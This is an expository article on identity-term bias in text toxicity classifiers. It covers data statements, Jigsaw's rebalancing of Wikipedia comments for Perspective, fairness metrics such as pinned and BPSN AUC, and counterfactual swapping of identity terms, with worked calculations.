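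Suppose that 100 pages contain the word "gay", 60 of them friendly and 40 hostile. If a blocklist meant to make the text less offensive removes 30 of the friendly pages because they also discuss sex, but only 5 of the hostile ones, the friendly share drops from 60% to 46% (30 of the remaining 65 pages). Hostile pages can survive because, as Bender and colleagues point out, a good deal of abuse contains no taboo words. They predicted that the blocklist would "undoubtedly" weaken the influence of friendly online spaces, which was reasonable in 2021, but they did not measure how much friendly text it removed.

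This is an argument for something like sentiment parity, but it differs from a balancing rule. Bender and colleagues object to the loss of favourable text, but they never suggest that a word needs a quota of hostile contexts or equal numbers of both. They also care about who is speaking. If a company hired people to write thousands of cheerful sentences about gay weddings, the counts might balance, but the dataset would still lack what gay people say to each other. Their argument also covers reclaimed slurs, which a list of ordinary identity terms leaves out.

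A count of friendly and hostile words would also miss some of the bias that worries them. Calling a woman's complaint about sexism a "tantrum", for example, belittles her without naming any group. A balanced dataset can also go out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors expanded their coverage of police shootings, including earlier cases. A model trained before that change would reflect the older coverage, however carefully its builders had balanced the text.

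### Deciding what to put in

Bender and colleagues recommend "a thoughtful process of deciding what to put in" rather than collecting everything and then removing what is unwanted. They point to teachers who use oral histories because written records overrepresent the views of colonizers. A dataset builder could likewise seek out communities that the web underrepresents. Bender and colleagues also recommend that builders budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget lets them document. Otherwise, builders incur what the paper calls documentation debt, where the dataset is undocumented and too big to document later.

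Following this advice would take a great deal of work. GPT-3's training data came to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 95 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 700 years to read it. Bender and colleagues accept that datasets would be smaller and models perhaps weaker, and they spend much of their paper arguing that the race for size isn't worthwhile anyway. Readers who disagree will find the advice much less attractive. Bender and colleagues also ran no experiment to show that a hand-picked dataset gives identity terms more favourable contexts than a filtered crawl of the same size. It probably would if the people choosing the texts had that aim in mind, but curators have blind spots too. Waseem and Hovy chose their search terms thoughtfully, with help from people who knew online sexism well, but the word "football" still ended up as a sign of abuse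 in their dataset.

### Doubts about audits

A builder who wants lexical parity has to check for it, and Bender and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so exhaustively. They value studies that demonstrate bias. One study they cite found that the language model BERT associated mentions of disabled people with negative words, and that texts about mental illness mentioned gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction too often. But they object to treating such tests as proof that a model is safe.

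One reason is that the program that scores sentiment or toxicity may itself be biased. One of their examples is Perspective, the toxicity classifier that rated Mexican food above Italian. Hiding the identity term from the scorer removes some of this bias, but not the bias that comes from words typical of a group's own conversations.

Another reason is that an auditor has to decide beforehand which groups to check. Most of the studies that Bender and colleagues cite began with categories from American discrimination law, such as race and gender. A list of identity terms drawn up that way could easily omit the names of Indian castes, and a dataset could then pass every test even if all its mentions of Dalits were insults. Longer lists help, but they still omit any group the auditor hasn't thought of.

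Human labels avoid the unreliable scorer, but people disagree about what is hostile. Bender and colleagues mention research in which men and women judged online sexual harassment quite differently. In the Waseem and Hovy data, an outside reviewer, a woman studying gender studies, checked the researchers' labels, and 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. Nearly all her changes were from hateful to harmless, so a word like "women" would probably have had a lower toxic share under her labels than under theirs, in the same tweets. A parity figure therefore means little unless the builder also reports who did the labelling, which a data statement records.

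### From nine elements to seventeen

In 2020 Bender, Friedman and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major held an online workshop where 38 people from 16 countries tried writing data statements for 29 datasets. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes how the results, and a comparison with a similar scheme, datasheets for datasets, led to a second version with 15 elements, including new sections on preprocessing and limitations.

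The third version has 17 elements. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, advise people to start drafting before they collect any data, so that the questions can influence the design. This matters for identity terms because someone who has to explain a search for "islam terrorism" in advance can ask what other tweets about Islam the dataset should contain.

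Three elements are especially relevant. Under curation rationale, builders who select from a larger collection must name the topics, keywords or filters they used and explain why. Under preprocessing, they can add technical details such as the exact search terms. Under limitations, they describe any problems they couldn't fully solve. According to the guide, a curation rationale can help to "ensure representativeness", but the guide includes no question about whether an identity term appears in both friendly and hostile contexts.

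No element covers how a dataset portrays the people it mentions. The guide defines a "data subject" as anyone who wrote a text or is referred to in it, but the sections on demographics cover only language users and annotators. A builder could fill in all 17 elements honestly without disclosing that every sentence about Muslims in the dataset is hostile or grim.

Still, the schema has room for that information. The table shows how the builders of the invented 1,000-sentence dataset described earlier might disclose the problem with "Muslim", assuming they found those sentences by keyword.

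| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3. Curation rationale | This dataset is for training a toxicity classifier. A random sample contained no sentences about Muslims, so the curators added ten by searching a news forum for "Muslim" together with "attack". |
| 9. Preprocessing and data formatting | Search: "Muslim" AND "attack". The curators removed duplicates and kept the ten most recent results. |
| 11. Limitations | All five harmless sentences with "Muslim" report bombings or arrests. None describes everyday life, and the curators do not know whether Muslims wrote any of them. A classifier trained on this dataset may flag harmless mentions of Muslims. Test it on such sentences before use. |
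| 12. Metadata | "Muslim": 10 sentences, 5 toxic (50%). All sentences: 1,000, of which 100 toxic (10%). |

The figures in the last row let a reader check base-rate parity quickly, but they are optional. The guide suggests using the metadata element for numerical measures of quality, and its only specific example is how often annotators agree. The entry under limitations would still be needed after the repair described earlier, which corrects the share of texts containing "Muslim" that are toxic but still leaves the word in negative contexts.

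A program could produce such figures for thousands of terms. McMillan-Major and colleagues prefer that people write data statements by hand, because they think that people who automate the writing stop engaging with the data. This reason is persuasive for the prose but not for the counts, since nobody can read samples from a million comments and judge what share of those containing a given word are toxic.

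### Uptake

Bender and Friedman estimated that writing a data statement takes two to three hours once the information is at hand. In one scenario they imagined, "Data Statement" has become an expected heading in research papers by 2022.

Evidence that researchers actually use data statements is more limited. In 2021 and 2022, the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, recommended that new datasets come with documentation, and named data statements as one of three suitable formats. Researchers have also used data statements to look for gaps in existing datasets. McMillan-Major and Bender cite data statements for a corpus of simplified Basque texts and a corpus of German Sign Language. They report "significant interest and uptake" in the first two years but give no count. The rival scheme, datasheets for datasets, had more than 1,000 citations by the time McMillan-Major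 and colleagues wrote their article, though a citation doesn't mean that anyone filled in a datasheet.

In another of the 2018 scenarios, meant as a warning, the main professional association for language technology proposes compulsory data statements in 2026 and adopts a standard in 2028. Papers from underrepresented regions then decline because reviewers reject them for incomplete forms, and many researchers stop building datasets and reuse old ones whose data statements they can copy. That would be a bad outcome for identity terms. By 2019 the Waseem and Hovy tweets were already by far the most widely used dataset for detecting abusive language, according to Wiegand and colleagues, and they have a data statement ready to copy. McMillan-Major and colleagues list, as an open question, what evidence there is that data statements reduce bias.

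## Wikipedia comments and the word "gay"

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google offshoot that makes Perspective, tried to repair a skewed dataset. It contained 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or harmless. The first classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

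Outsiders found the same fault in Perspective soon after its release in 2017. The news site Engadget reported that Perspective rated "I am a gay black woman" 87% toxic, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a data conference, show a score of 0.82 out of 1 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today".

According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had already found that the model did well on ordinary test data and had checked that the raters' labels were accurate. Neither check could reveal this fault, because every label in a one-sided dataset can be correct. A second audit found that most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were toxic. That probably overstates the pattern in the Wikipedia comments, where it seems to hold for "gay" but not for the other terms whose frequencies Dixon and colleagues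 published.

### How far one word shifts a score

"Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Dixon and colleagues don't report what share of the comments with "gay" were toxic, but Bayes' rule gives it:

P(toxic | gay) = P(gay | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(gay)

In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same base rate, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). That is roughly 368 toxic comments and 271 harmless ones.

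A naive Bayes classifier would learn this imbalance directly. "Gay" is in 3% of toxic comments and 0.235% of harmless ones (271 of about 115,500), so it multiplies the odds of toxicity by 12.8. An average comment has a 9.6% probability of being toxic, which is odds of 0.096 / 0.904, or about 0.106. Multiplying by 12.8 gives odds of about 1.36, or a probability of 58%. If the other words are neutral, a site that removes everything above 50% would remove "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues used neural networks, so these are not their models' scores.

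For "gay" to match the base rate, the 368 toxic comments would have to be 9.6% of all comments with the word. That requires about 3,465 harmless comments, roughly 3,200 more than the dataset had. (Adding comments also lowers the base rate of the whole dataset slightly, and matching the new rate takes about 3,300 additions.) The table repeats the calculation for other terms. Dixon and colleagues published the first two columns of figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

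| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Share toxic | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | 3,200 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 310 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 770 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% | 80 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 130 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% | 260 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% | 130 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% | 0 |
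| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | 0 |

Adding about 25 each for "transgender" and "islam" brings the total to roughly 4,900. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620, which is close considering how coarsely they rounded the frequencies. If these estimates are right, about two thirds of the additions were for a single word.

### Adding harmless passages

The new examples came from Wikipedia articles. Talk-page comments would have been a better match, but harmless ones with these terms were rare, which was the original problem, and people would have had to label a great many comments to find enough. Dixon and colleagues assumed that article text is harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked were. At that rate, about 23 of the 4,620 additions had the wrong label, too few to do much damage.

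They balanced each term separately within each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier, a convolutional neural network (which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words), was sensitive to length. Suppose 300 of the short comments with "gay" are toxic and 50 are harmless. If all 3,200 new passages are long, the toxic share of comments with "gay" matches the base rate overall, but 86% of the short ones are still toxic. The network can then learn to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse in short comments, including harmless ones like "I am a gay man".

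Dixon and colleagues compared three models with the same design. They trained the baseline on the original comments, the balanced model on those comments plus the 4,620 chosen passages, and the control on the original comments plus 4,620 passages picked at random from Wikipedia articles. The control let them separate the effect of the chosen passages from the effect of adding more text. They trained each model ten times because training a neural network gives slightly different results each time.

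### Measuring uneven errors

Dixon and colleagues could use the general test set of 31,866 comments to check whether the repair hurt accuracy, but it contained few harmless mentions of most groups. They therefore wrote sentence templates and filled them with each of their 51 identity terms, producing about 77,000 sentences. Half were harmless, such as "[term] people are just like everyone else", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all [term]".

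One of their measures is the false positive equality difference. Let FPR be the share of all harmless template sentences that the model flags, and FPR_t the share among harmless sentences containing the term t. The measure is the sum over all terms:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

Suppose there are three terms, each in the same number of sentences, and the model wrongly flags 50% of the harmless sentences with "gay", 10% of those with "deaf" and none of those with "Canadian". The overall rate is 20%, and the three terms' differences from it add up to 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. The false negative equality difference is calculated the same way from the toxic sentences that the model misses. Both measures are zero if the model has the same error rate for every term, even if that rate is high.

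Both also depend on the score at which the model starts to flag a comment. Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold that made the false positive and false negative rates equal on the general test set. But some sites sort comments by their raw scores, so the researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on a threshold. The usual choice is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

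AUC can miss bias if researchers compute it for each group separately. In a simulation by Dixon and colleagues, a model gave much higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each group, it still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.93 for all three. Pinned AUC detects the bias because it ranks comments from one group together with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. It was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short". The pinned AUC equality difference is the sum of the absolute differences between each term's pinned AUC and the AUC on all the template sentences together.

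### Results

| Measure | Baseline | Balanced | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, general comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Equality difference, pinned AUC | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

Balancing made false positives 29% less uneven across terms, with almost no loss of performance on general comments. On the template sentences, the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 4.8% to 4.0%. The control did slightly worse than the baseline on every measure, so the improvement came from the identity terms in the added passages, not from having more text.

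The equality differences presumably add up all ten training runs, since a sum over 51 terms from one run can't exceed 51. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. That is a worthwhile gain for 4,620 free examples, but more than two thirds of the gap remained.

Because every added passage was harmless, the model might have learned to treat all comments about gay people as harmless and begun to miss abusive ones. The false negative rates are mildly reassuring because they became more even across terms. They could still have risen equally for all terms, but that would be hard to reconcile with the better AUC on the templates.

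### Articles, templates and a list of 51 terms

Encyclopedia articles and online arguments differ in style, so a network could learn to classify the added passages correctly by their style alone. "Gay" would then cause no more errors in those passages, and training on them would do little to change how the network treats the word. The gain on the templates shows that this didn't happen completely, since "I am gay" isn't written in an encyclopedic style. A partial effect may still explain why so much bias remained.

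People's descriptions of themselves would be a closer match. TechCentral.ie's *Google reclaiming identity labels to improve machine learning abuse filters* reports that Google set up stalls at Pride events in Sydney, Auckland and San Francisco in 2018. Visitors could anonymously write down the labels they use for themselves and a statement about themselves and the people they love. Google wanted these statements mainly for testing models, and a few stalls would be unlikely to yield thousands of training examples for a single word.

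The template sentences are also much easier to classify than real comments. "[Term] people are gross and universally terrible" is obviously toxic with any term because of its other words. Real comments include sarcasm, quotations and arguments in which the hostility is a matter of opinion.

The list of terms was another weakness, because Dixon and colleagues could only repair and test words they had thought of. They hoped to automate the search for affected terms, and Twitter later tried something similar. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues trained a simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether Twitter's own abuse model would wrongly flag it. They then read through the 350 words that most strongly predicted a false positive. Many were on Jigsaw's list, including "gay", "deaf" and "transgender".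 But the words also included "Jew", "woman", "girl" and "POC" (people of color), which were not on the list, as well as reclaimed slurs and the names of places such as Palestine and Ethiopia. The method favours common words, as Yee and colleagues acknowledge, so it can overlook small groups.

### Why Jigsaw replaced pinned AUC

Pinned AUC works only on carefully balanced test sets. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* by deleting half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay". This raised the pinned AUC of the first version of Perspective's classifier from 0.87 to 0.91 for that term, making the model appear less biased although it had not changed.

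Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, one for each way of pairing a harmless text with a toxic one when either may contain the identity term. Nearly all the bias against "gay" appears in the AUC that compares harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences that don't. When half the sentences for each term are toxic, each AUC has a weight of 25%. If half the harmless "gay" sentences are removed, the weight of that AUC drops to about 17%, so the bias has less effect on the average. The original experiment didn't have this problem because its templates were balanced, unlike real comments.

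Borkan and colleagues proposed reporting the parts separately, leaving out the one that doesn't involve the group:

| Measure | Harmless texts | Toxic texts | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | about the group | about the group | The model can't tell abuse from harmless text about this group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | about the group | all others | False positives for this group |
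| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | all others | about the group | False negatives for this group |

They added a more sensitive measure, the average equality gap. For harmless texts, it is the probability that a text about the group scores higher than a text from the rest of the data, minus one half. It is zero if the two kinds of text get similar scores, and 0.5 if texts about the group always score higher. They defined a matching gap for toxic texts.

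By then, Jigsaw had applied the repair to Perspective, and these measures showed its effects in more detail. The table compares the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier on template sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap for harmless texts, version 1 | Gap for harmless texts, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
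| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence about someone else more often than not. By version 6 that had become uncommon, but a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored harmless sentences about other groups 97% of the time. Jigsaw had lowered the scores of harmless sentences about gay people below those of most toxic sentences, but not to the level of harmless sentences about other groups. A site that removes only the highest-scoring comments would see a big improvement, but a site that sorts comments by score would still push harmless comments about gay people toward the toxic end. In its defense, Jigsaw said it was concentrating on false positives at the high thresholds that most of its customers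 use, according to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*.

The oddest case is "bisexual", which was less common in toxic Wikipedia comments than in the others. A classifier that only counted words would therefore treat it as a sign that a comment was harmless. Yet Perspective gave harmless sentences higher scores when they contained the word, and the increase was larger in version 6 than in version 1. The network may have applied what it had learned about "gay" to "bisexual" because the words are used in similar ways, much as Speer's program carried "illegal" over to "Mexican". If so, developers can't fix the scores for one term by balancing the data for that term alone. This explanation is a guess, since Perspective's training data may instead have differed from the published comments.

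### Civil Comments

Template sentences contain only the terms their writers chose. Borkan and colleagues therefore built a test set from real comments on the Civil Comments platform. Raters judged the toxicity of about 1.8 million comments and, for 450,000 of them, also marked which groups the comment referred to. Human raters can recognize a phrase like "same-sex marriage" as a reference to a group, even though it names no group on the usual lists.

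Overall, 8.0% of comments were toxic. The rate was 28.4% for comments about gay or lesbian people, compared with 22.8% for heterosexual people, 21.3% for transgender people, 15.0% for men and 13.7% for women. The rates for men and women are well above the 9.6% and 9.1% quoted earlier for the same platform, presumably because the two studies used different rules for counting a mention or a toxic comment. A reference to gay or lesbian people thus raised the odds of toxicity about 4.6 times, compared with 12.8 times for the word "gay" in the Wikipedia comments.

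Researchers still use the dataset, which remains skewed. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) found that 61% of toxic comments in the part with identity labels referred to some group, compared with 40% of harmless ones. Both shares are higher than in ordinary discussion because Borkan and colleagues used a model to select some comments likely to mention a group.

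Perspective showed more bias on these real comments than on the templates. Version 6 was clearly better than version 1 on comments under 100 characters, the length for which Jigsaw had added the most harmless text. It had hardly changed on comments of all lengths taken together, partly because there was less bias to remove in longer comments. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text, didn't improve even among short comments. This pattern is good evidence that the added text caused the improvement, although Jigsaw may have changed other things between versions and this comparison had no control model.

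Borkan and colleagues published results for each group. Later papers often condense such results. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), for example, averages each of the three AUCs across terms. An average makes models easier to compare, but with 50 terms it barely changes if a model improves a lot on one term and gets a little worse on many others.

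### A trial with real tweets

Yee and colleagues then tested the remedy on real posts instead of encyclopedia text. Twitter used its abuse model to decide which tweets not to recommend to people who don't follow the author. The model's training data came partly from a random sample and partly from tweets that an earlier version had scored highly or that users were likely to report. Selecting tweets by score or likely reports over-represents hostile uses of a word, as a keyword search does. This bias can also reinforce itself, because a model that scores tweets with a certain word too highly sends more of those tweets to the annotators.

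For each keyword, the researchers added a random sample of tweets containing it, half as many as the harmless tweets with that keyword already in the data. In total, they added about 46,000 tweets to roughly 515,000, and five annotators judged each one.

BPSN AUC rose for some keywords and fell for others, and further experiments did not explain which keywords improved. The gap between the best and worst keyword narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264, while AUC on a random sample of tweets fell from 0.963 to 0.961. Yee and colleagues preferred the new model but described the gains in fairness as minimal.

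This test was harder and more realistic than the one on Wikipedia comments, but it applied the remedy less fully. Yee and colleagues didn't aim for the base rate or balance by length. About one in six of the random tweets they added was abusive, compared with one in eleven in the original data, so on average the additions could only move a keyword's toxic share toward one in six. Using real posts solves the problem of style, but a dataset builder who wants parity needs more of them and has to pay people to label them all.

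### Perspective after the repair

Later tests of Perspective repeatedly found that the same few words raised toxicity scores. AlgorithmWatch's article *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. Adding "as a gay" or "as a Black person" made a text much more likely to count as toxic than adding other descriptions of its author.

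*Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection* (Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues, 2023), from the games company Ubisoft, is the most detailed later test. It combined 46 terms with 22 templates in the style of game chat, such as "you play like a [person]", to make 16,008 lines. Four employees labelled 1,363 of them, and a program extended their judgements to the rest. The paper then estimated how many percentage points each term added to the chance of a toxic label. "Gay" added 3.9 points in the human labels and 16.1 in Perspective's. "Lesbian" added nothing in the human labels and 12.7 points in Perspective's. But "Muslim" added only 1 point and "Mexican" none, so by this measure the problem had narrowed to a few words.

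At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 14% of the lines, while 51% were toxic by the human standard. It caught 63% of the toxic lines containing "gay" and 48% of those containing "Mexican". Its flags were also mistaken more often on "gay" lines (17%) than on "Mexican" lines (10%). A model that relies heavily on an identity term will catch more abuse of the group it names and also silence more of that group's members. Van Dorpe and colleagues acknowledge that four employees of one company are a narrow basis for a human standard.

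Adding harmless examples does not help with words missing from a model's training data. The ConceptNet blog reported in 2017 that Perspective gave higher scores to names such as "DeShawn". Perspective's developers attributed this to how it handled words outside its vocabulary, which happened to include all the names typical of white Americans.

Nobody outside Jigsaw can say how much of the remaining bias comes from one-sided text. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and pointed out that Jigsaw never documented who labelled its data. The training text, the instructions to raters and the raters' own views could each produce the same high score. Jigsaw also retrained the model without telling users which version they were getting. When other researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known collection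 of prompts for language models, the number scored as toxic fell by 49%. Someone who found less bias against "gay" in 2023 than in 2019 therefore couldn't tell whether Jigsaw had corrected how the model scored that word or lowered scores in general.

Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless credit Jigsaw with being unusually open for a company. Jigsaw published the original failure, then used about 2 million Civil Comments for a public contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site. Perspective has drawn some of its criticism because outsiders had so much material to examine, and less open competitors may be no better.

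Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

The Wikipedia and Civil Comments data will outlast Perspective, and their skew may too. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare how Perspective scored existing comments with and without a given identity term, but from January they will no longer be able to use it to score new sentences.

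## Swapping one identity term for another

Jigsaw had to search Wikipedia for harmless sentences about gay people. Counterfactual augmentation instead makes new examples out of sentences already in the dataset, by copying them with a different identity term. It has four steps:

1. Find every sentence that contains a word from a list of identity terms.
2. Choose one or more other terms from the list as replacements.
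3. Copy the sentence with each replacement, and give the copy the original's label.
4. Add the copies to the dataset and retrain the model.

Suppose a dataset has ten sentences, three of them toxic, and the list has only two terms, "gay" and "straight". Four of the sentences contain one of these terms:

| Original | Label | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are disgusting" | toxic | "Straight people are disgusting" |
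| "Shut up, you gay idiot" | toxic | "Shut up, you straight idiot" |
| "My gay cousin fixed the sink" | harmless | "My straight cousin fixed the sink" |
| "The play is about a straight couple" | harmless | "The play is about a gay couple" |

Adding the four copies changes the toxic shares as follows:

| Sentences containing | Toxic before | Toxic after |
|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
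| "straight" | 0 of 1 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| neither | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| all sentences | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Both terms now appear in the same four contexts, so they have the same toxic share, 50%, and the dataset meets cross-term parity, version (b). Swapping can't change that share, which is the toxic share of the four original sentences combined. The dataset still fails base-rate parity, version (a), because only 36% of all its sentences are toxic. In naive Bayes, each term would multiply the odds of toxicity by 1.8. This problem is new for "straight", which appeared in no toxic sentences before the swap.

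Adding harmless text can lower the toxicity rate the two terms share, and swapping lets each new sentence count for both terms. Eight harmless sentences about gay people, each copied with "straight", would bring each term to 2 toxic sentences in 12, or 17%, the same rate as in the rest of the dataset.

Swapping also evens out the words that appear around each term, which adding harmless text may not do. In the invented dataset of 1,000 sentences, "gay", "Muslim" and "deaf" each had a toxic share of 50%, and a full swap would not change that. But "Muslim" would now appear in the sentences about weddings and "gay" would appear in the reports of bombings, so all three terms would have an average sentiment of about −0.4. The swap would also produce a lot of odd sentences, such as reports of bombings that describe the bombers as gay.

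### Swapping in a toxicity classifier

At Google, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared augmentation with two other methods on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. One, blindness, replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the model can't tell which group a comment mentions. The other, counterfactual logit pairing, penalizes the model during training for scoring a comment and its swapped copy differently. If g(x) is the model's raw score for comment x (its logit, before conversion to a probability) and x′ is a copy with a random swap, training minimizes the sum over all comments of

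prediction error + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The copy needs no label, because the penalty only compares the two scores.

Garg and colleagues then measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity changed, on average, when they swapped identity terms in short harmless comments from another forum. The gap was 0.140 with ordinary training and 0.127 with augmentation. Logit pairing with λ = 1 cut it to 0.007, and blindness reduces it to zero by design. On harmless template sentences, augmentation instead raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the methods.

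Augmentation probably did so little because a model can often get a copy's label right from the other words, so the labels put little pressure on it to score both versions equally. The scores for one harmless sentence, "Some people are [term]", show how the methods differ:

| Term | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Blindness | Logit pairing (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
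| straight | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Blindness had the same flaw as the ten-sentence example. It gave the sentences about gay, straight and Muslim people the same score, but a site that deletes everything scoring above 0.5 would delete all three. Logit pairing also gave them equal scores, which happened to be low.

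"Christian" was one of 12 terms that Garg and colleagues had kept off the training list to test whether the repairs would carry over to new words, so it did not receive the high score under blindness. The repairs mostly did not carry over, as the average gap for those terms was 0.091 with ordinary training, 0.087 with augmentation and 0.076 with the best version of logit pairing.

### Which words to swap

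If a repair has little effect on words outside the list, a longer list should help. Klu and Sethi built a longer list, TIDAL, from 1,419 basic entries (tables in their paper give 1,277 and 1,565) and expanded these with plurals, misspellings and combinations such as "trans folks". Each entry records the kind of group, whether the term can be an insult, and whether it has a sense unrelated to identity, as "black" does. A program that ignores such senses when swapping terms will change "the White House" to "the Black House".

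To tell the senses apart, Klu and Sethi tried a filter that keeps a word only if it describes a person. On Civil Comments, the filter cut false alarms for race and nationality from 4,079 to 2,764 but raised the number of missed mentions from 32 to 586. Matching words against the list without the filter got a better overall score. Matching alone may be the right choice for counting mentions, but when terms are swapped, every false alarm produces a nonsensical copy.

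Klu and Sethi chose the five terms least similar to the original, according to a word embedding, as replacements. Of the classifiers they compared, the one trained with the resulting copies had the highest overall accuracy and the most even accuracy across groups. However, they tested it on template sentences, in which the terms are interchangeable by design.

### Swaps that change the label

Step 3 assumes that the copy should have the same label as the original. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs where it shouldn't, such as "That's so gay", which is an insult, and "That's so straight", which isn't. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves the post hateful,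 but with "women" it no longer makes sense as hate speech. Augmentation would still label the "women" copy hateful. Logit pairing would push its score and the original's together, which could make the model fail to flag the original post.

Attacks on different groups use different language. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, trained classifiers on hate speech against one group and tested them on hate speech against others. A classifier trained on attacks on Jews had an F1 score of 79.9 on attacks on the same group, 25.5 on attacks on Muslims and Arabs, and 14.3 on attacks on women. The words most typical of these attacks included "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. "Send them to the ovens" is a threat against Jews because of the Holocaust, but it doesn't have the same history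 behind it if the target is Canadians.

The case against swapping is somewhat weaker than these results suggest. Most of the typical words were names and slurs for the groups themselves, so part of the drop may have occurred only because a classifier had rarely seen the other groups' names. Swapping would fix that part. Scores also fell less between similar targets. The classifier trained on attacks on Muslims and Arabs scored 57.3 on attacks on Jews.

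Garg and colleagues examined the errors introduced by their own method, logit pairing. Among test comments with identity terms, ordinary training caught 83 toxic ones that logit pairing with λ = 5 missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. Logit pairing was right and ordinary training wrong on only 20 comments, none of them asymmetric. So about a third of the newly missed comments were toxic partly because of whom they named, which leaves the other two thirds unexplained.

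### Leaving out doubtful swaps

One remedy is to swap terms only in harmless comments. Garg and colleagues reasoned that if a comment is toxic because of a stereotype about one group, most swaps will make it harmless, whereas a harmless comment will usually stay harmless whichever group it names. An exception is a harmless mention of "black power", which a swap can turn into "white power".

Logit pairing with this restriction still led the model to treat identity terms as nearly interchangeable in toxic comments, where the gap fell from 0.241 with ordinary training to 0.029. The restricted training had given the terms very similar vectors, and a model uses the same vectors whether or not a comment is toxic. Keeping asymmetric pairs out of training therefore didn't preserve the distinctions those pairs depend on.

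The restriction also means that augmentation no longer guarantees equal shares. In the ten-sentence example, copying only the two harmless sentences would leave "gay" at 50% toxic and "straight" at 0%. Klu and Sethi face the same trade-off because they copy only comments whose label shouldn't depend on identity, which they judge from human ratings of identity-based attacks.

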